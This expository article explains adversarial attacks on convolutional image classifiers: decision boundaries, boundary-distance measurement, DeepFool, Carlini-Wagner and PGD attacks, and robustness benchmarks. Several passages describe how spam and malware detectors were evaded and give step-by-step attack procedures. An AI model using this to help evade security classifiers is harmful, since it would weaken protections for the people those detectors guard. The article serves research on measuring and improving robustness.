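# How Altered Data Makes Convolutional Neural Networks Misclassify: Attacks Measured Against the Decision Boundary

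## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the two places data can be altered

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises what an image shows. It takes the image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three if the image is in colour), and returns a score for each possible class, such as "cat", "lorry" or "ostrich". A training procedure, rather than an engineer, derives the rules that turn pixels into scores from a large set of images that people have labelled.

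Someone who wants a convolutional neural network to make mistakes can alter either the images it receives once it is in use or the images it learns from. Adversarial machine learning studies both kinds of attack. In either case, the trained network divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class, and it makes an error whenever an image lies on the wrong side of the boundary between two regions.

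### From pixels to logits

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. An ordinary colour photograph is a point in a space of many thousands of dimensions. The network is a function from the space of its input images to a short list of scores, and it computes this function in layers.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, then shifts the filter along and repeats. The sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle or a blob of one colour. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position ("shared weights"), a filter that detects an edge in one corner also detects it in the others.

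Sharing weights also keeps their number down. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) lists the layer sizes of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. Its first layer without sharing connects 9,216 inputs to 4,096 outputs and needs almost 38 million weights.

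After the sums, the layer replaces every negative value with zero. Without a step like this, a stack of these layers could do no more than a single one. A pooling layer often follows. The most common kind keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, which shrinks the map and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. Later convolutional layers apply their filters to these maps instead of to raw pixels, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The final layers connect every input to every output and produce one number per class, called a logit. AlexNet produces 1,000 logits. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one without changing their order.

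### Training and the data distribution

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the standard theory, in which a learning problem of this kind begins with a distribution over pairs (x, y). Here, x is an image and y is its correct label. This data distribution is the imagined source of all the images the network might meet, each with its own frequency. Dogs on grass, for example, are much more common in it than dogs on rooftops. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs, so developers use a finite sample from it, the training set.

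Training fits the network's weights w to that sample by making the average loss small:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ L(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training images and L is the loss, a penalty for a poor answer. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

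Developers then measure accuracy on a second sample from the same source, called the test set. High accuracy on the test set is good evidence that the classifier will perform well on typical images from that source, but much weaker evidence that it will perform well on images somebody has deliberately searched for.

### The decision boundary

For an image x, the network computes a logit zₖ(x) for each class k. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of images where zᵢ(x) = zⱼ(x) and no other logit is higher. A small step off the boundary makes the network predict i on one side and j on the other.

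Many practical systems have only two classes. The positive class is the one the system exists to find, such as tumours, spam or malicious files, and the negative class is everything else. A single score is then enough:

g(x) = z₊(x) − z₋(x)

The classifier labels an input positive where g(x) is above zero and negative where it is below, so the boundary is the set where g(x) = 0. An operator may prefer a threshold other than zero. Raising it produces more false negatives (positive cases labelled negative), while lowering it produces more false positives (harmless cases that trigger an alarm). A false-negative rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. For example, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) counted the malicious files that evaded a detector with the false-positive rate held at 0.5%.

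### Moving the point or moving the boundary

Suppose an image has two pixels, of brightness x₁ and x₂, and a trained classifier scores it with g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The decision boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. An image with both pixels at 0.6 scores 0.2, so the classifier labels it positive.

In evasion, the adversary changes the image so that its point crosses the line. Darkening the pixels to 0.45 and 0.5 lowers the score to −0.05, and the classifier labels the image negative. In poisoning, the adversary leaves that image alone and alters the training data, so that training produces a classifier with a different line, perhaps g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.3. The original image at (0.6, 0.6) now scores −0.1 because the line has moved past it. In a real network the boundary is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions, but the two attacks differ in the same way.

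Evasion requires control of the image when the classifier is used, and a separate change for each image unless the adversary finds one that works on many. Poisoning requires access to the training data, but it can then cause errors on unaltered images. Poisoning is also harder to compute. Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns* that an adversary who wants the best poisoned examples has to retrain the classifier repeatedly on modified candidates. Backdoor attacks combine evasion and poisoning. The adversary plants a pattern in the training data that the network learns to react to, then adds the same pattern to a test image. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

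Images can also end up on the wrong side of a boundary without an adversary, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a classifier trained on images of summer roads is given images of snowy ones. This is natural distribution shift, in which the test images come from a different time, place or set of conditions than the training images. It can lower accuracy as an attack does, but the change does not depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes this distinction, noting that learning methods that cope with drift allow the source of the data to change over time but do not allow that change to be a function of the classifier. A spammer's changes are such a function, since he rewrites his message because of what the filter catches. A method that handles drift may therefore still fail against an adversary.

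Random noise also differs from an attack in that it pushes an image in no particular direction, and in a space of many dimensions hardly any of a random push points towards the nearest boundary. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Attack perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a small network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise of size 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

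### What the adversary wants and knows

An evasion attack is targeted if the adversary chooses the wrong class in advance (for example, "ostrich") and untargeted if any wrong class will do. With only two classes the distinction disappears, because there is only one wrong class. "Targeted" also has a second sense, which causes some confusion. Biggio and Roli reserve the word for attacks on particular samples or users, and call an attack with a chosen wrong class "error-specific". Researchers on poisoning mostly use "targeted" in this second sense. In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, for example, a targeted poisoning attack changes the prediction on a small number of selected samples.

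Adversaries also differ in what they know. A full-knowledge, or white-box, adversary has the network's architecture, weights and training data. Few real attackers have all three, but researchers assume they do because a defence that holds against the best-informed adversary should also hold against less-informed ones.

A query-only or black-box adversary can only submit images and see the answers. Some systems return scores, which show whether a small change has brought the image nearer to the boundary. Others return only the predicted class, so the adversary has to locate the boundary by finding where the class changes. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The adversary can also train a substitute network and use full knowledge of it to make altered images that may also fool the real one. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that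 query-only attackers have "zero knowledge". Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what the training images looked like.

Among defences, the one that recurs most often is adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed to raise its loss.

### From spam filters to photographs

The subject began with email spam filtering, which Dalvi and colleagues described in 2004 as a game between a classifier and an adversary who wants positive cases to pass as negative. Every change to a message has a cost to the adversary, since a sales pitch with half its words replaced sells less. The adversary's best move is therefore to find what they called the message's "minimum cost camouflage", the nearest version, measured by cost, that the filter classifies as negative, and to use it only if the gain exceeds the cost. Most later work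 on images builds on the same idea, with pixels in place of words.

Their adversary knew everything about the filter. A year later, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption. Its adversary starts with only one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can query the filter about others. If she changes the blocked message into the passed one, a single feature at a time, the filter's answer must flip at some step, and the feature changed at that step has a nonzero weight. Line searches then recover the relative weights of the other features. For linear classifiers (a weighted sum and a threshold) with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that a manageable number of queries gets the adversary as close as she likes to the smallest change that evades the filter.

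All this concerned linear classifiers, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would hold up better. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 test in which the most aggressive evasion its designers could devise worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files. The designers credited the classifier's nonlinearity, but their attack was one suited to linear classifiers. In the same year, Biggio and colleagues published a method that follows the slope of the score g downhill from the malicious side. On PDF files, where the adversary could add keywords but not remove them, five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear classifier. An adversary who had to work from a substitute classifier trained on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

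Neural networks at first looked much more robust in these experiments because the attack was weak. Their score is almost flat far from the boundary, so the search had no slope to follow and stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each file towards known harmless ones, the search no longer stalled and more files evaded detection.

Szegedy and colleagues came to the same phenomenon in late 2013 from a different starting point. According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify a picture of one thing as another. The group expected the background or the object's shape to change. Formally, for an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r such that the network assigns x + r to class l, with all pixel values still in the permitted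 range. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately.

For every network and every sample they tried, they could produce a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They altered photographs so that AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich", and over 64 examples the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps out of 255. In another test, they trained a two-class car detector on top of a large network's features, then altered pictures it had recognised as cars so that it no longer did. They named such images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, as the history of spam filters would suggest, though many readers had thought it was particular to deep networks.

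More surprisingly, images altered to fool one network could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Test digits altered to fool one network also fooled a differently sized network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. The second figure is modest, since these networks misread about 2% of ordinary test digits. Enlarging the perturbations to size 0.1 raised the rates to 98% and 43%, whereas random noise of that size produced error rates below 3%. None of these networks was convolutional, and the paper had only early, qualitative evidence of similar behaviour in AlexNet. Still, two networks that shared no training images made many of the same mistakes, so the errors could not be accidents of one training set. An adversary might therefore not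 need access to the network under attack.

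## Measuring how far an image is from the decision boundary

A correctly classified image may lie deep inside its region or just short of the boundary, and the prediction is the same in both cases. Boundary distance separates the two. It is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. For an image x with correct label y, finding it means solving a minimum-norm problem:

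minimise over δ: ‖δ‖

subject to: the class with the highest logit at x + δ is not y, and every pixel value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Here δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size in a chosen norm. An image that the network already misclassifies has a distance of zero. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) point out in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* that, strictly speaking, there is no closest misclassified image, because for any point beyond the boundary there is another slightly nearer to it. Researchers therefore measure the distance to the boundary itself.

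### Four norms

An image's distance from the decision boundary depends on how one measures the size of a change to the image. The l0 norm counts the values that change, however much each one changes. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

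The table applies all four to a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so one grey level is 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Change to the image | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one grey level | 3,072 | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.0039 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The first change is invisible, and the second appears as a white dot. The dot is the smaller change under l0 and l1 but the larger under l2 and l-infinity. (Some researchers count a colour pixel once rather than three times, which makes the dot's l0 size 1.) An adversary with an l-infinity budget can alter every pixel faintly, while one with an l0 budget can alter only a few pixels, but as much as she likes.

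### The exact distance for a linear classifier

The problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. Its score is g(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary, where the score is zero, requires w·δ = −g(x).

How far can a perturbation of a given size move the score? Hölder's inequality gives the limit:

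|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm applied to the weights is the dual of the norm applied to the perturbation. The l2 norm is its own dual, and l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary must therefore have size at least |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q. A perturbation of exactly this size also does reach it, so

boundary distance = |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbations that reach the boundary. In l2, each pixel value changes in proportion to its weight, which moves the image straight towards the boundary. In l-infinity, every value changes by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The distance formula ignores the limits on pixel values, so the real distance can be larger. For the two-pixel classifier described earlier, with both weights equal to 1 and a score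 of 0.2, the l2 distance is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, and the l-infinity distance is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

In an example with 3,072 inputs, weights of 1 or −1 and a score of 10, the l2 norm of the weights is √3,072, about 55.4, so the l2 distance is 10/55.4 = 0.18. The l1 norm of the weights is 3,072, so the l-infinity distance is 10/3,072 = 0.0033, which is less than one grey level. Both distances describe the same perturbation, because when the weights are equal in size, the smallest l2 change also moves every value by the same amount. In a stored image, where values move in whole levels, the adversary would have to shift 2,550 of the 3,072 values by one level each. To change as few values as possible, she would need to move at least ten, each across the whole range from 0 to 1.

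The score alone does not measure distance, because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary. The dual norm in the distance formula cancels this doubling. Similarly, a network can assign a very high probability to an image close to its boundary.

With more than two classes, the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest value of (z_y − z_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖_q over every other class k. The nearest boundary may be with a class other than the one with the second-highest logit, because a lower-scoring class may have weights that differ more from those of the correct class.

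### Approximations for deep networks

A deep network's boundary is curved, and no formula gives the distance to it. But over a small enough region, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient of its score (how fast the score changes with each pixel value). Dividing the score by the dual norm of the gradient gives a quick estimate of the distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared this estimate with boundary points they had located directly, using a fully connected network that distinguished ships from planes based on 200 numbers summarising each image. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was about half the true distance. For images farther away, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more.

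DeepFool improves on the estimate by repeating it. The algorithm calculates the logits and their gradients at the current image, treats the network as linear, and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation. It repeats these steps from the new point until the predicted class changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. On one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image. The optimisation used by Szegedy and colleagues took over 50 seconds and produced slightly larger perturbations. DeepFool is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step at each point without considering later ones, so it may miss the smallest perturbation.

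The slower optimisation was a penalty method, an approach that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took further. The requirement that the image be misclassified is awkward for an optimiser, so a penalty method moves it into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise over δ: c‖δ‖² + P(x + δ)

P is large while the network still predicts the original class and small once it predicts the wrong class the adversary chose. If the constant c is too large, the optimiser keeps δ so small that the image never crosses the boundary, and if c is too small, the image crosses but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The method therefore solves the problem repeatedly to find the value of c that gives the smallest successful perturbation.

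Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of P can make a large difference. Cross-entropy can serve as P, but it keeps falling after the image crosses the boundary, so it rewards moving the image farther. The Carlini-Wagner penalty is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the chosen class's logit, and it is zero once the chosen class has the highest logit. From then on, the optimiser can lower the objective only by making δ smaller.

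Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead searched on the boundary itself for the point nearest to x at which two classes have equal probability and no other class has a higher one. They called this the closest flip point. The optimisation problem can have several local minima, so an algorithm may return a point that is not the nearest. To check for this, they used several algorithms, which almost always converged to the same point. For fewer than 5% of images, one type of algorithm found a closer point.

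They also compared flip points with a fixed-budget attack, which makes the wrong class as probable as it can within a set distance. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the attack produced a misclassified image 0.494 from the original, although the closest flip point was only 0.178 away. Another image was 2.14 from its closest flip point, so the same attack could not succeed on it. From that failure, one could infer only that the distance was probably more than 0.5.

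Bisection can remove much of the excess in such a result. It starts with one correctly classified image and one misclassified image, and tests the image halfway between them. If the network classifies the midpoint correctly, the midpoint replaces the correct end of the line. Otherwise, it replaces the incorrect end. Ten tests narrow the crossing down to about a thousandth of the original line. The crossing found this way may still be far from the nearest one, because the line may point in a poor direction or cross the boundary several times. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along the gradient's direction, the crossing was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point. Most of the error in the quick estimate therefore came from assuming a constant slope, and much less came from the choice of direction. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the permitted range of pixel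 values before reaching a boundary.

An adversary who sees only the predicted class can also estimate the distance, since bisection uses nothing else. She starts from any image in another class and bisects towards the original until she has a point just beyond the boundary. She then tries many small random perturbations of this point and notes which ones leave it misclassified. The average of those perturbations, minus the average of the rest, points roughly at right angles to the boundary, as the gradient would. She takes a step in that direction, bisects towards the original again and repeats the process. If the boundary is curved, she may end at a point that is closer to the original than its neighbours on the boundary but not the closest of all.

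### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The distance from an image to a misclassified image found by an attack is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A failed attack does not give a lower bound, because the search may have missed a misclassified image. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction. For the linear classifier, the two bounds are equal, since Hölder's inequality gives the lower bound and the explicit perturbation gives the upper one. For deep networks, they usually differ. The quick gradient estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

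Weak attacks can make this gap very misleading. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image tested, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed to find misclassified images that did exist.

An attack can also stall where the score is flat, as Biggio and colleagues' first attack on neural networks did. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss and found that many gradients away from the boundary were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

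Even comparisons of one network's robustness over time can be wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by a one-step gradient attack, and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Measurements with the one-step attack exaggerated the effect of this training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Distances measured on trained networks

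To compare networks with different input sizes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the l2 size of each perturbation by the l2 norm of the image. The average was 20% on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, 2.3% and 3.0% on two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.27% and 0.19% on two networks for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The one-step attack gave 3.5% and 4.7% for the same two ImageNet networks, which would put the boundary more than ten times as far away.

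A recent theorem predicts distances of about this size, although for untrained networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at an l2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The expression ‖x‖/√d equals 1.8% of the image's norm for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, and about 0.26% for an ImageNet network with 150,000 inputs. The match with the measured values is loose because the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. For MNIST, with 784 inputs, the same expression gives 3.6%, far below the 20% that DeepFool found.

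More recent measurements show how much the training method matters. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared two ResNet-50 networks (50-layer convolutional networks) trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially. It used 100 test images that both networks classified correctly, and scaled the results to each network's clean accuracy.

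| l2 size of perturbation | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% |

For nearly half the images, the ordinary network's boundary was within 0.1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by less than half a grey level. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. A much larger network with ordinary training had distances similar to the ordinary ResNet-50's. Distances were longer on MNIST, where an adversarially trained network still had 69% accuracy under a perturbation of size 2, compared with 2.7% on CIFAR-10. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset, the norm and the scale of the pixel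 values.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked how far images were from the boundary during training. They trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each of 40 epochs (passes through the training data). Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then declined and never returned to its peak, even as accuracy kept improving. Training images were no farther from the boundary than test images. Misclassified images were much closer to it than correctly classified ones.

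The distance shrank while test error was still falling, which counts against overfitting as the cause. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with adversarial images, the same network design kept most of its distance, so it was large enough to combine accuracy with distance. They had no firm explanation for the decline. Part of it may have come from DeepFool getting better at finding nearby errors as training went on, since DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance. They recommended checking the result with other attacks and with certified lower bounds.

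### Combining attacks

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on an image's distance from the decision boundary, so one can run several attacks on the same image and keep the smallest distance. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues made this systematic. They started with seven minimum-norm algorithms and added random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. A greedy procedure then divided a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network) among them, always adding the queries that brought the largest improvement per query. They built the combinations on 17 networks trained to resist attack and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

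The result is a curve showing, for each budget ε, the share of images whose measured distance exceeds ε. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is one point on this curve. The usual benchmark, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence and gives one such point. With 12,000 queries per image, the new combinations traced the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in l1, 12 in l2 and 10 in l-infinity. For one ImageNet network at an l2 budget of 3, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3%, and the combination lowered this to 15.5%.

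At the standard l-infinity budgets, however, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger. The new combinations matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks and were 0.2 percentage points behind on average, so someone who needs a single l-infinity figure has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

The curves are more useful for comparing networks. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. The ranking also depended on the norm, and the network that ranked first in l-infinity was in the bottom half in the other three norms. Additional queries can only lower a curve, so if a test with few queries already places a new network below an established one at every budget, a test with more queries is unnecessary.

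All the attacks follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could still look stronger than it is. The method also scores each combination against the best result from the whole pool of attacks. A score of 99% means that the combination almost matches the pool, but the true distance to the boundary could still be much smaller than any the pool found.

### Where norms fail as measures of similarity

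Small norms are attractive because a small enough change cannot alter what a person sees, but a change with a large norm can also go unnoticed. For example, hardly anyone would notice if a 32-by-32 photograph were shifted one pixel to the right, yet almost every value would be replaced by that of its left-hand neighbour. If neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, the l2 size of the shift is 0.05 × 55.4, or roughly 2.8. If the photograph has a black edge against a white background, the l-infinity size is close to 1, the largest possible.

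A perturbation of size 2 was enough to make even the adversarially trained network misclassify nearly every image. The harmless shift is therefore a larger change in the l2 norm than an attack that almost always works. The network may well classify the shifted image correctly because of its shared weights. Boundary distance measures only how far away the nearest misclassified image is, and many correctly classified images lie farther away. Testing how well a network handles shifts requires measuring them in their own units, such as pixels of movement or degrees of rotation.

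There is also no fixed l2 size at which people begin to see something else. Paiton and colleagues show altered images for their adversarially trained network, including a ship with a perturbation of 1.12 that could pass for a car at first glance. A horse with a slightly larger perturbation, 1.2, is still plainly a horse. Carlini and Wagner accept that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and use the standard ones because earlier work had used them.

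A harder case for the measure comes from images that change beyond recognition without changing class. Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reversed the usual attack. Instead of following the gradient to raise the loss, they took many steps that lowered it, so that the image moved far from the original while the network continued to assign it the original class. They tried four methods of this kind on four ImageNet networks, with 1,000 correctly classified images. At the largest perturbation size, where people could no longer make out the content, the network under attack still gave the original label to between 43.5% and 94.4% of the images, depending on the network and method. The other three networks gave that label to less than 4%. (The paper reports sizes of up to 10,000 without making clear which norm they refer to. It cannot be l-infinity, which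 stops at 255 on the paper's pixel scale.)

These images arise partly because a network with 1,000 classes and no "none of these" option must assign every noise pattern to a class, so each class region is bound to contain some images that nobody would recognise. Boundary distance cannot detect this kind of error because it measures only how much an image must change before its label does, not whether the label should change. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every possible image "dog" has no decision boundary, so every picture of a dog is infinitely far from being misclassified.

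## What an attack on test images optimises

In most published attacks on image classifiers, the adversary does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. She sets a budget ε in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise over δ: L(w; x + δ, y)

subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every pixel value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Training chose the weights w to make the loss L small, and the adversary now chooses δ to make it large.

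A minimum-norm search estimates how far an image is from the boundary. A fixed-budget attack only tests whether that distance is within ε, and the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack is the measured robust accuracy at ε. The adversary gains nothing by using less than her budget, so her perturbation is often much larger than necessary. But she has no penalty constant to tune and knows in advance how much computation the attack will take. Both advantages matter for adversarial training, which needs a freshly perturbed copy of every training image.

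The adversary wants to maximise the error, which is 1 if the network misclassifies the image and 0 otherwise. The error is constant except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so its gradient gives no direction to follow. The adversary therefore maximises a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack of this kind treats the loss as linear. For a small perturbation,

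L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Only the last term depends on δ. It is a sum over the pixels, each contributing its gradient times its change. As with a linear classifier, the best choice under an l-infinity budget is to change every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and the budget is 0.1, the attack changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which should raise the loss by 0.08.

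*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation. For a two-class linear classifier, it gives the exact maximum of the loss if the limits on pixel values are ignored. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. With the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits.

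In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a full step of size ε may overshoot a peak in the loss or miss it. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, a CIFAR-10 network trained on images perturbed by the one-step method. By the end of training, the network correctly classified 75% of unaltered test images and 94% of those altered by a one-step attack, but only 1.5% after a ten-step attack with the same budget. The one-step method produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them.

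### Projected gradient descent

The ten-step attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss.) With an l-infinity budget, it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel.
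2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image rather than at the original.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

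A pixel with an original value of 100 out of 255 and a budget of 8 grey levels can take any value from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105, the step is 2 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. With an l2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer.

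PGD may stop at a local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD.

This has held up fairly well for their own networks. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Croce and Hein later used stronger attacks on released versions of these networks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), and found robust accuracy only 3.0 percentage points below the reported figure on CIFAR-10 and 1.1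 points below it on MNIST. PGD badly overestimated the robustness of many other networks, partly because of the loss it maximised.

### Cross-entropy and the margin

An adversary who maximises cross-entropy can choose the wrong perturbation even if she finds the exact maximum. Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and two perturbations within the budget produce these logits:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Highest wrong logit minus correct logit | Prediction |
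|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.01, −0.01) | 1.09 | −0.01 | Class 1 (correct) |
| (0, 0.1, −10) | 0.74 | 0.1 | Class 2 (wrong) |

The logits (0, −0.01, −0.01) spread the probability almost evenly, so the correct class, class 1, gets only about a third of it but is still the most probable. With (0, 0.1, −10), class 1 gets nearly half, but class 2 gets slightly more. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is higher for the first perturbation, even though only the second causes a misclassification.

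The problem grows with the number of classes. A network always classifies an image correctly if it gives the correct class a probability above 1/2, and always misclassifies it if that probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Between these values, either outcome is possible. With 1,000 classes, this range covers cross-entropies from 0.69 to 6.91. With two classes the range disappears, so a detector that only separates positives from negatives does not have this problem.

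Robey and colleagues trace the fault to a substitution that is sound in training but not in an attack. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. Training pushes the bound down, which limits the error beneath it. An attack pushes the bound up, which guarantees nothing about the error. Their remedy is to maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one:

maximise over δ and over every class j other than y: zⱼ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

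If the maximum margin is above zero, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error. If it is below zero, no perturbation within the budget causes one. Maximising the margin is therefore equivalent to searching for a perturbation that causes an error, and it still provides gradients to follow. Robey and colleagues run a separate gradient attack towards each wrong class and keep the perturbation with the largest margin.

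Carlini and Wagner's penalty already used a difference of logits, so the main novelty is the argument for using it. The guarantee also applies only to the true maximum, which gradient steps may not reach. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks available, the method still gave robust accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, using 30 steps per class, a single start and far less computation. The number of runs per image rises with the number of classes, from nine on CIFAR-10 to 999 on ImageNet.

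Cross-entropy has a separate weakness that also affects two-class networks. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 has this effect without changing any prediction. On one CIFAR-10 network built to resist attack, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again.

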